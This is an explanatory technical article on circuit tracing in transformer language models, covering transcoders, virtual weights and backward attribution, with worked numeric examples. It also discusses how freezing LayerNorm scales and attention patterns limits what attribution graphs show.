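# Finding circuits in transformers by tracing attributions backward and merging the paths into a graph

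## The parts of a transformer that can be traced

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining what a language model computed on a particular piece of text. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. The researcher picks one quantity inside the model, such as the score for a candidate next word, and calculates how much each earlier component contributed to it. The researcher then does the same for the largest contributors, and continues back to the words of the prompt. Each chain of contributors is a path, and the paths together form a graph. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gave an algorithm that does this automatically, and the AI company Anthropic extended it in 2025.

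Tracing of this kind works because transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a surprising amount of their work by plain addition.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of a little over 50,000 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learned in training. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small), each with an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

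Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something from that vector and adds the result back:

stream before the MLP = stream before the layer + outputs of the attention heads

stream after the layer = stream before the MLP + output of the MLP

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything that heads and MLPs have added at that position so far. A later component that takes a weighted sum of the stream therefore takes a weighted sum of these separate terms, so we can calculate how much each contributed to the result.

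The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's computation unchanged. Researchers therefore describe directions in the stream and rarely refer to individual coordinates.

The shortest path through the model skips every layer and carries the embedding along the residual stream directly to the unembedding. This path can only capture which tokens tend to follow the current one, as “Obama” follows “Barack”. More complex behavior comes from the layers. To study it, researchers often trace the difference between two logits, since anything that raises both equally cancels out. *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023) uses the logit for “she” minus the logit for “he” as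 one such target.

### Attention heads

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one token position to another. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. For a head at destination token t:

output at t = sum over source tokens s of A(t,s) × W_OV x_s

Here x_s is the residual stream at token s, which is t or an earlier token. The number A(t,s) is the attention weight from t to s, and W_OV is a fixed matrix.

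Elhage and colleagues split an attention head into two parts. The QK circuit (for query and key) compares the streams at t and s to produce the weights A, which determine where the head reads. The OV circuit (for output and value) is the matrix W_OV, which determines what the head copies from there. The separation between these parts causes an odd error in small one-layer models. Suppose a head at “in” or “at” attends back to “keep”, and its OV circuit turns “keep” into a higher logit for “mind” and for “bay”. That helps with “keep in mind” and “keep at bay”. But the OV circuit has no access to the destination token, so the same head must also promote “keep in bay” and “keep at mind”. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the matrices.

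The attention weights A depend nonlinearly on the residual stream. Once they are recorded on a prompt and held fixed, the rest of the head is linear, and its output splits into a contribution from each source token. Circuit tracing relies on fixing the weights this way, so the resulting graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended where it did.

### MLP layers and LayerNorm

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each token position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In the standard design, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The simplest such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

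The MLPs' nonlinear activation function is the obstacle to tracing. Two earlier components might together push a neuron over its threshold when neither would alone, and then there is no natural way to divide the output between them. Researchers can't just leave out the MLPs, because they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

LayerNorm is a smaller complication. Before a sublayer reads the stream, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so each component affects the scaling of all the others, but tracing methods treat the divisor as a constant.

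### From neurons to sparse features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated things, so they are less suitable as the units of a circuit than they first appear. A list of the 40 neurons that contributed most to an output is of little use if nobody can say what any of them responds to. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues reported that they had made little headway with MLP neurons, and they confined their main analysis to models without MLPs.

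The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model that needs more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that takes a vector from inside the model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large learned dictionary. In a made-up example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE might split the vector at “me” in “Sally threw the ball to me” into features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports.

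An SAE describes a vector at one place in the model, but not how the model computed it. Suppose that, on one prompt, a feature for Polish surnames just before an MLP layer affects an SAE feature just after it. Thousands of neurons lie between the two features, each with its own nonlinearity, so a measurement on one prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the later feature is inactive on some prompts where the Polish surname feature is active.

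A transcoder replaces that whole middle part. It is a wide, sparsely active network that takes the input of an MLP layer and tries to produce the same output as the MLP. For an input vector x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z holds the feature activations, most of which are zero on any given token. Each row of W_enc is one feature's encoder vector, the direction the feature reads from the stream. The matching column of W_dec is its decoder vector, the direction the feature writes. The biases b_enc and b_dec are learned constants.

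For example, a feature in a two-dimensional toy model might have the encoder vector (1, −1), the encoder bias −0.5 and the decoder vector (0, 4). On the input (2, 1), the weighted sum plus the bias is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the feature has activation 0.5 and adds (0, 2) to the output. On the input (1, 1), the result is −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature adds nothing.

Training minimizes this loss over a large body of text:

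loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the MLP's output and the transcoder's output. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. An SAE has the same two equations and the same penalty, but its first term is ‖x − SAE(x)‖² because it reconstructs its own input. So an SAE on the MLP output is given the vector it has to reconstruct, while a transcoder has to predict that vector from the MLP's input.

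Transcoders can be very wide. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each for the Qwen-3 models. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

The harder task seems to make transcoders worse than SAEs only a little, if at all. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference too small to be meaningful. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, their transcoders matched or beat SAEs on the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity, though they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) made a cleaner comparison on an image generator, with identical architectures and training for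 both, and transcoders matched or modestly beat SAEs in all six settings. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that published comparisons disagree about the ranking. Transcoders are worth using mainly because they span the MLP.

The case against neurons has since weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector when they should have used the neurons' activations. Switching to activations alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method as well, roughly 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement task. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that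 many features are close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies make up about half of all feature activity. They also found that a neuron is about as readable as a transcoder feature when it is strongly active, but noticeably less readable over its full range.

Transcoders still do better than neurons on narrow concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase 76% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. So the choice of unit is less settled than it seemed in 2024. The tracing procedure doesn't depend much on this choice, because a neuron in the standard design also reads along one fixed direction and writes along another.

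### Contribution and removal

A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for some behaviour. Its nodes are units such as features or attention heads, and the same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes. Its edges carry the influence of one node on another. A path is a chain of connected nodes, which the tracing algorithm builds backward from the target. A component's attribution is the signed share of the target's value that the method assigns to it.

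To ablate a component, a researcher removes its output, reruns the model and measures what changed. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which is less likely to put the model in a state that never occurs in practice.

A component's contribution to an output can differ from the effect of removing it. For example, a house might need 6 kilowatts of heat to stay at 20 degrees, with a wood stove supplying 2 and a boiler on a thermostat supplying the rest. If the stove goes out, the boiler makes up the difference and the house stays at 20 degrees. The thermostat supplies no heat, but without it the temperature would soon be wrong. Both cases occur in transformers. Later layers respond to a changed residual stream and can make up for a missing component, and a component that only affects an attention pattern can matter a great deal even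 though its attribution is zero.

Dunefsky and colleagues used ablation on prompts such as “The war lasted from 1737 to 17”, which GPT-2 small has to continue with a later year. They replaced one MLP layer with its transcoder, kept only the features whose activations varied most across prompts, and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 features, the model performed better than it did with the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply because it raised the logits of all years about equally, and removing it improved performance.

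### Where the method came from

In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues showed how to expand a small attention-only transformer into a sum over end-to-end paths, with attention patterns held fixed. Dunefsky and Cohan turned this into a backward procedure in December 2023. Their procedure starts from a logit difference, carries a vector back through the OV matrices of a chosen path, and approximates each MLP by its gradient at one point. In June 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replaced those gradients with transcoders and added an automatic greedy search for the paths. They describe their algorithm as largely based on the 2023 work. In March 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues presented Anthropic's attribution graphs, for an 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing* and for Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper. They call the core logic “essentially the same” as in the 2024 algorithm, but they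 use cross-layer transcoders and compute the full graph for a prompt before pruning it.

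## How much one component contributes to another

The 2024 algorithm and Anthropic's attribution graphs use the same basic score for how much one component contributes to another on a given prompt.

### From one feature to another

Let the target be a transcoder feature T in a late layer, and let x be the residual stream at T's token just before that layer's MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues write f_enc for a feature's encoder vector and f_dec for its decoder vector. Then:

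activation of T = ReLU(f_enc(T) · x + b_enc(T))

If T is active, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so T's activation is the dot product f_enc(T) · x, ignoring the bias for now. Since x is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, this dot product splits into one term for each. An earlier MLP with output y contributes f_enc(T) · y.

The next step replaces that MLP with its transcoder, which outputs a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation z. The MLP's term now splits into one term per feature. For an earlier feature j at the same token:

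contribution of j to T = z_j × (f_dec(j) · f_enc(T))

The first factor is the activation of j on this prompt. The second factor measures how closely the direction j writes aligns with the direction T reads. It contains only trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call it a virtual weight, because it acts like a connection between the two features although the model stores no such number. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its virtual weight uses the sum of the decoder vectors it writes before T reads the stream.

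### A worked example

The following made-up network has one token and a two-dimensional residual stream. It has no attention, no biases and no transcoder error.

| Node | Layer | Value | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (embedding) | – | 1 | – | (1, 0) |
| A | 1 | 2 | (2, 0) | (0.5, 1) |
| B | 2 | 4 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| C | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (1.5, 0) |
| T (target) | 3 | 9 | (1, 0) | – |

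The stream starts as the embedding, (1, 0). Feature A takes the dot product of the stream with (2, 0), which gives 2, and adds 2 × (0.5, 1) = (1, 2). The stream is now (2, 2), so B has activation 4 and C has activation 2. They add (4, 0) and (3, 0), the stream becomes (9, 2), and T has activation 9.

Each weight is the dot product of a decoder vector with a later encoder vector. B and C are in the same layer, so neither contributes to the other.

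| From | to A | to B | to C | to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | – | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | – | – | – | 1 |
| C | – | – | – | 1.5 |

Each node's direct contribution to T is its value times its weight to T. B contributes 4, C contributes 3, and A and E contribute 1 each, for a total of 9. C has a larger weight to T than B, but it contributes less on this prompt because it is half as active.

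### What the weights mean for other prompts

If an earlier feature becomes one unit more active and nothing else changes, the target's pre-activation (its value before the ReLU) changes by exactly the weight between them. Apart from a rescaling by LayerNorm, this holds on every prompt, so researchers can use the weights to learn things that a measurement on one prompt doesn't show, such as whether English surnames would have the same effect as Polish ones.

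Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Two layer-0 features had unusually large weights to one layer-6 feature. To see what each layer-0 feature responds to, the researchers calculated its de-embedding, the dot product of its encoder vector with every token embedding in the vocabulary. One feature scored highest on pieces of Polish surnames, such as “kowski”, and the other on English surnames, such as “Hawkins”. So the layer-6 feature probably responds to surnames in general.

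The weights don't show how active the earlier feature usually is, or whether the two features are ever active on the same token. On one input, three other layer-0 features made the largest contributions to that layer-6 feature. Dunefsky and colleagues checked how well weights predict average contributions over a dataset. For a layer-5 feature reading from layer 0, the ten features with the largest weights included six of the ten largest average contributors. For a layer-8 feature reading from layer 2, they included only three. Even three is far better than chance with thousands of features to choose from, but the overlap fell to 44% and 14% for the top 50 features. The check covered only two target features, which is very few to generalize from.

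Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. When millions of features share one residual stream, each has some weight to every later one, and two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them by accident. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

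Their remedy is to multiply each weight by a statistic of how the two features activate together. For an earlier feature i and a later feature j with activations a_i and a_j:

TWERA = weight × average(a_i × a_j) / average(a_j)

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is the average contribution of feature i to feature j along the residual stream, weighted toward tokens where j is strongly active. It is zero if the two features never activate together, however large the weight between them. Ranking connections by TWERA made many more of them interpretable. But some tiny weights also rose to the top, so the activation statistics did more than remove accidental connections. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the result then depends on the dataset, which limits its value as a method based on weights. Ameisen and colleagues had more success with raw weights when they kept only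 features that were active on two-digit addition prompts, and most of the remaining connections made sense.

### Carrying the target backward

In the worked example, B contributes 4 to T, and the next step is to find where that 4 came from. B's encoder vector shows what activated B, but each source's contribution has to be expressed in units of T.

Let f' be the vector whose activation the researcher is currently explaining. At the start, this is the encoder vector of T. A node with output y' then has the attribution a' = f' · y'. If x' is the residual stream that the node read, the method needs a new vector f with the property:

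f · x' = a'

This is the propagated feature vector. An earlier component that added y to the stream has the attribution f · y along this path.

Dunefsky and Cohan start from the simplest case, a node that multiplies its input by a matrix W. Since f' · (W x') equals (Wᵀ f') · x', where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, the new vector is Wᵀ f'. An attention head works the same way once its attention pattern is held constant. The part of its output that comes from source token s is the attention weight times W_OV x_s, so:

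f = attention weight × W_OVᵀ f'

This vector applies to the residual stream at the source token. For example, suppose f' = (1, 0), the attention weight is 0.5, and the head turns (p, q) into (2q, p). If the stream at the source token is (3, 1), the head turns it into (2, 3) and adds half of that, (1, 1.5), at the destination. The contribution to the target is (1, 0) · (1, 1.5) = 1. The formula gives f = (0, 1), and (0, 1) · (3, 1) is also 1. The target depends on the first coordinate at its own token and, through this head, on the second coordinate at the source token. Dunefsky and colleagues treat such a vector as a feature. Its de-embedding shows which tokens would raise the target most if the head attended to them.

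A transcoder feature i has the output z_i f_dec(i), so its attribution is z_i × (f' · f_dec(i)). If the feature is active and has no bias, z_i equals f_enc(i) · x'. Substituting this gives:

f = (f' · f_dec(i)) f_enc(i)

The part in brackets is a single number, so the new vector always points along the feature's encoder vector, or directly against it if the number is negative. Whatever the target, a path through B continues with what activated B, scaled by B's weight to the target. For a head, the direction of the new vector depends on the vector that went in.

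For B in the worked example, f' · f_dec is 1 and the encoder vector is (1, 1), so f = (1, 1). B read the stream (2, 2), and (1, 1) · (2, 2) = 4, as required. A added (1, 2) to that stream, so it accounts for 3 of the 4, and the embedding (1, 0) accounts for the other 1. Tracing back one more step through A gives the vector 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0). Its dot product with the embedding is 3, so all of A's share came from the embedding.

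### Why the attributions add up

The stream x' is the sum of everything that earlier components added to it. If f · x' equals a', then a' must also equal the sum of f · y over all those components:

a' = sum of f · y over all earlier outputs y

A node's attribution equals the sum of the attributions of everything that feeds it. The sum must include token embeddings and learned biases, which have no inputs and so end the paths that reach them. Dunefsky and colleagues state this rule for the ideal case in which transcoders reproduce the MLPs perfectly.

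Applying the rule repeatedly pushes the whole value of the target back to the sources. In the worked example the only source is E, and five paths with a non-zero contribution connect it to T:

| Path, from the target back | Value of E × weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| T, E | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| T, A, E | 1 × 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| T, B, E | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
| T, B, A, E | 1 × 2 × 1.5 × 1 | 3 |
| T, C, A, E | 1 × 2 × 1 × 1.5 | 3 |

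The sixth possible path, through C alone, contributes nothing because the weight from E to C is zero. The other five contributions add up to 9, as the four direct contributions did. Each set accounts for the whole 9, so adding the two sets together would count it twice, and the rule for merging paths has to avoid this.

A path's contribution is the value at its source times the weights along the path. The features in between only have to be active, so the table doesn't include the activations of A, B and C. In a real transformer, the product also includes the attention weights and LayerNorm scales on the path.

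### Thresholds, biases and negative contributions

The derivation assumed that the target was active. If it wasn't, the ReLU has replaced the sum of its inputs with zero. The same condition applies with other activation functions. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders that keep only the k largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. The pairwise formula is unchanged, but it holds only for a target whose activation is among the k largest. It also can't show that one feature pushed another out of the top k.

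Before the threshold, contributions add, which limits what a feature can compute in one step. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature for "the sum is 5" that takes the two numbers of an addition as separate inputs. If it is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of additions use the same four inputs and so have the same total pre-activation. A model that adds correctly therefore needs intermediate features, and they found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For this reason, a direct contribution is rarely the full explanation, and tracing has to continue through several layers.

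Dunefsky and colleagues ignore the encoder bias when they derive the pairwise score, but the attributions add up correctly only if it is included. The toy feature from the introduction to transcoders, with encoder vector (1, −1), bias −0.5 and decoder vector (0, 4), had activation 0.5 on the input (2, 1). If the target reads the direction (0, 1), the feature's attribution is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The propagated vector is 4 × (1, −1) = (4, −4), and its dot product with the input is 4, twice the correct value. Counting the bias as another source, with an attribution of −0.5 × 4 = −2, brings the total back to 2. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues have no encoder bias, so a feature's pre-activation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

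Ordinary features can have negative attributions too, when one writes against the direction that another reads. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes “Michael Jordan plays the sport of”, features related to basketball raised the logit for basketball and lowered the one for football. Because attributions can be negative, they are not percentages. If a feature receives 5 from one component and −3 from another, its activation is 2, and the first component has contributed two and a half times the total. When there are large attributions of both signs, a single one can be correct and still explain little about why the total has the value it does.

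Tracing attributions backward misses a component that suppresses a feature completely. If the second component contributed −6, the pre-activation would be −1 and the feature would be inactive. The feature's attribution to every later target would then be zero, so a search starting from one of those targets would never reach the component that switched it off.

### Comparison with gradients

Dunefsky and colleagues note that their procedure computes input times gradient, an older attribution score that multiplies a component's value by the rate at which the target changes with that value. For curved functions, the product need not match the output. At x = 3, x² is 9, but its gradient is 6, and 3 × 6 is 18. An active feature without a bias is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the product is exact. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) makes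 the same point about whole graphs. For a given input, transcoders and the OV circuits of attention heads form a strictly linear graph, so attribution requires no linear approximation of a nonlinear function.

Researchers can also calculate input times gradient across an MLP with SAEs, but the gradient then changes with the input and has no fixed factor to study separately. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the gradient along the residual stream is the virtual weight, which doesn't change with the input.

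The gradient also depends on which parts of the network are held fixed. In the worked example, the gradient of T with respect to A is 0.5 if B and C are fixed. Multiplying it by A's activation gives the direct contribution, 1. If B and C can change, the gradient is 0.5 + 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 1.5 = 3.5, and the contribution through all three routes from A to T is 7. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes direct contributions by blocking gradients at all transcoder features. A single backward pass from a target then gives the weights of all the edges into it.

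### Comparison with ablation

Removing A from the worked example changes B from 4 to 1 and C from 2 to 0, so T falls from 9 to 2. The drop of 7 matches A's contribution over all routes, not its direct contribution of 1. Ablation and attribution agree here because no feature had to go below zero.

Attribution and ablation give different results when removing a component pushes a feature below its threshold. Suppose a feature receives 3 from each of two components and has a bias of −4, so its activation is 2. Removing either component would lower the pre-activation to −1 and the activation to 0, so by ablation each component is responsible for the full 2. Their attributions are 3 and 3, with −4 for the bias. Ablation shows that the feature needs both components, which the attributions alone don't make obvious. But the attributions add up to the activation, and one backward pass gives all of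 them, while ablation requires a new run of the model for every component.

The two measures agree fairly well in practice. Ameisen and colleagues calculated how strongly one feature influences another through all paths in their graphs, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first feature changed the second in the original model. Influence through all paths also predicted effects on the model's output clearly better than direct contributions alone. However, they held attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, so the comparison leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where heads attend.

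## Treating LayerNorm and attention patterns as constants

Unlike the trained weights on a path, LayerNorm scales and attention weights change with the prompt. The model computes both from the residual stream, so an earlier component can affect the target by changing them. Researchers exclude this influence by freezing both. They run the model once on the prompt, record every scale and attention weight, and treat the recorded values as constants.

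Ameisen and colleagues propagate gradients from the target back through the original model, but stop them at MLP outputs, attention patterns and LayerNorm divisors, so everything the gradients still pass through is linear. In 2026 *DifFRACT* applied the same approach to an image generator, using a single constant for biases and other fixed terms.

### The LayerNorm scale

After subtracting the mean, and leaving aside the learned scale and shift, LayerNorm is:

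LayerNorm(x) = (√d / ‖x‖) × x

Here d is the number of dimensions and ‖x‖ is the length of x, so the output always has length √d. Freezing holds √d / ‖x‖ constant at its value on the prompt. Whenever the backward trace crosses a LayerNorm, the method multiplies the propagated feature vector by this constant.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe the constant as the ratio of the vector's norm before LayerNorm to its norm after, but the multiplier has to be the inverse of that ratio. Dunefsky and Cohan derive the factor √d / ‖x‖, times the learned scale, which is the norm after LayerNorm divided by the norm before. For example, if a 768-dimensional vector has length 100, LayerNorm shrinks it to √768, or about 27.7, so the right multiplier is 0.277. Code that used the ratio as first described would multiply by 3.6, which is 13 times too large.

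The researcher needs a separate scale for every LayerNorm and every token position, because the vectors entering LayerNorm differ in length. Dunefsky and Cohan found that their average length varied widely between layers. Length also varies between tokens. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium is typically close to ten times as long as the others.

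### An exact sum and a wrong prediction

Suppose that LayerNorm only divides by length, and that two components have written a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 4) to the stream. The stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the normalized vector is (0.6, 0.8). A target that reads the direction (1, 0) has the value 0.6. There are three ways to say how much each component matters:

| Measure | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
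| Attribution with the scale frozen at 1/5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Component times true gradient | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Fall in the output when the component is deleted | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

With the scale frozen, a gets all the credit, because b writes nothing in the direction that the target reads. The true gradient also includes the effect of a and b on the vector's length. At (3, 4) the gradient is (0.128, −0.096). The score for b is negative because b lengthens the vector, which shrinks the normalized value of a.

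The gradient scores add up to zero for any stream and any target, because scaling the whole stream doesn't change LayerNorm's output, so a small step along the stream's own direction has no effect. We freeze LayerNorm so that we can divide the 0.6 between the components, which isn't possible with the true gradient.

But the frozen attribution wrongly predicts that deleting b will leave the output unchanged. Deleting b changes the stream to (3, 0), which normalizes to (1, 0), so the output rises from 0.6 to 1. The frozen attribution happens to predict the effect of deleting a exactly, while the gradient is close for b but far off for a. So freezing gives an exact sum on this prompt but can still mispredict the effect of an intervention.

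The gap between the first two scores follows a simple rule. For any component c:

frozen attribution − gradient score = output × (c · x) / ‖x‖²

The fraction is c's share of the stream's squared length, which is 9/25 for a and 16/25 for b. A component with a small share gets nearly the same score either way. But the shares of all components add up to 1, so the differences between the two scores add up to the entire output.

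### Direction and size

Dunefsky and Cohan asked how far LayerNorm turns a feature vector. The true gradient points in the direction of the frozen vector with its component along the stream x removed. In the two-vector example, removing this component turns the vector by 37 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the component is usually very small.

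Their Theorem 1 makes this precise. If the entries of the feature vector are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and d is at least 8, then:

expected angle < 2 arccos √(1 − 1/(d − 1))

For GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, the bound is about 4 degrees. The factor of 2 appears because subtracting the mean also removes one direction, and the proof adds the two angles. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, doesn't subtract the mean, so its bound is about half as large. Trained feature vectors are not random draws, and Dunefsky and Cohan offer the theorem only to motivate their measurements.

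They calculated feature vectors for three tasks, with and without the LayerNorm gradients. The lowest cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.998, or an angle of 3.8 degrees, for predicting pronouns. That path crossed several LayerNorms, which may explain why it had the largest angle. Three vectors are a small sample, but they agree with the theorem.

Both results concern only direction, not size. Even for direction, a small angle is not very reassuring, because the part that the true gradient loses lies along x, the vector that the method multiplies with the feature vector to get an attribution. However small the angle, the true gradient's product with x is zero, while the frozen vector's is the full output.

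Another experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan gives some idea of how wrong the size can be. They paired 300 prompts containing a male name with 300 containing a female name, and scored the model's gender bias in predicting occupations. The average score was −2.9 for male names and 5.0 for female names. They then added just enough of one feature vector to the stream at each male name to make the stream's dot product with that vector match its value at the paired female name. If the model had been linear and relied only on that vector, the score would have risen to 5.0, but it rose to −0.5, less than a third of the way. Adding twice as much of the vector brought the score to 4.9.

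The vector pointed in a useful direction, but the predicted size of its effect was more than three times too large. LayerNorm may not be the main cause of this error, because the vector belonged to a single attention head, other heads could read the same name, and attention patterns could change.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Comparing models with and without LayerNorm is a cleaner test. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) introduced the idea, and Baroni and colleagues extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the divisor in one LayerNorm with a fixed average, trained the model a little longer so it could adjust, then moved on to the next. This took 300 training steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest. On a filtered collection of varied text, the models without LayerNorm had a loss only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the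 best comparison model.

They then measured how well frozen attributions match the effect of deletion. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, they calculated the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token, with the final LayerNorm's scale frozen. They compared this with the head's true direct effect, which they found by subtracting its output from the final residual stream, recomputing LayerNorm and recording the change in the logit. Over 1,000 sequences, the average difference was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% interval: 30% to 66%). By the same measure, the two-vector example has an error of 40%.

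The error was zero in the model without LayerNorm because dividing by a constant is linear. Fine-tuning alone didn't help, since a control model with the same amount of extra training but intact LayerNorms had an error of 58%.

The 49% figure means that the frozen contributions don't reliably predict what happens after a deletion. They still add up to the logit, so the figure doesn't make them wrong as shares of it. The figure applies to single logits. By the rule above, the gap grows with the target's value, so it would probably be smaller for the difference between two logits, where anything common to both cancels.

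Some neurons act like b in the example. Confidence neurons, in the last MLP layer, have large output weights but push all logits up or down by about the same amount, which alone would leave the model's probabilities unchanged. But they also lengthen the residual stream vector, so the final LayerNorm shrinks the differences between logits and the prediction becomes less certain. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of any of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average, the model's loss rose. In the version without LayerNorm, the same replacement had no effect. A graph that traces a logit difference with frozen LayerNorm scales would give these neurons almost no attribution, even though they affect the original model's predictions.

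LayerNorm turned out to matter less for attribution patching, a different approximation that uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one prompt into a run on another and records how the output changes. Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 small has to choose the right name. Removing LayerNorm made the estimates no more accurate, although many researchers had expected LayerNorm to be a major source of error. The team concludes that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinearities, which are the attention patterns and the MLPs that transcoders replace.

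The models without LayerNorm are useful for checking a method, but their predictions are overconfident, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using them as proxies for the original models.

### What a frozen attention pattern hides

An attention head gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Freezing the attention pattern keeps the final weights and discards the calculation that produced them, so the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to those tokens.

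Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the prompt “The National Digital Analytics Group (N”, which it completed with “DAG”. The attribution graph has three main paths, starting from “Digital”, “Analytics” and “Group”. Each leads through features that promote the word's first letter to features that promote “DAG”. In the graph, “National” has minimal influence on the output. But the model has to skip that word, because its N is already in the prompt, and take letters from the other three. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that “National” acts mainly by influencing where heads attend, which the graph doesn't show.

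Treating attention patterns as constants sometimes leaves out nearly the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes “I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt” with “Sally”. The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first “Sally” to the logit for “Sally”. This shows that the model predicted “Sally” because a head attended to the earlier “Sally”, but not why the head attended there instead of to some other word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write that this gap makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts.

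### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues fill part of the gap by applying attribution to the scores themselves. Let x_q be the residual stream at the token that is attending (the query) and x_k the stream at the token it might attend to (the key). Before the softmax, a standard head's score is:

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

W_QK is a fixed matrix of trained weights. If an SAE describes x_q as a sum of feature vectors u_i and x_k as a sum of feature vectors v_j, the product expands into one term for each pair:

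score = sum over i and j of u_iᵀ W_QK v_j + terms for biases and SAE errors

The terms add up exactly to the score. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers rank them by size and study the largest. If a LayerNorm comes before the head, they have to linearize it first, so this method also relies on freezing the LayerNorm's scale.

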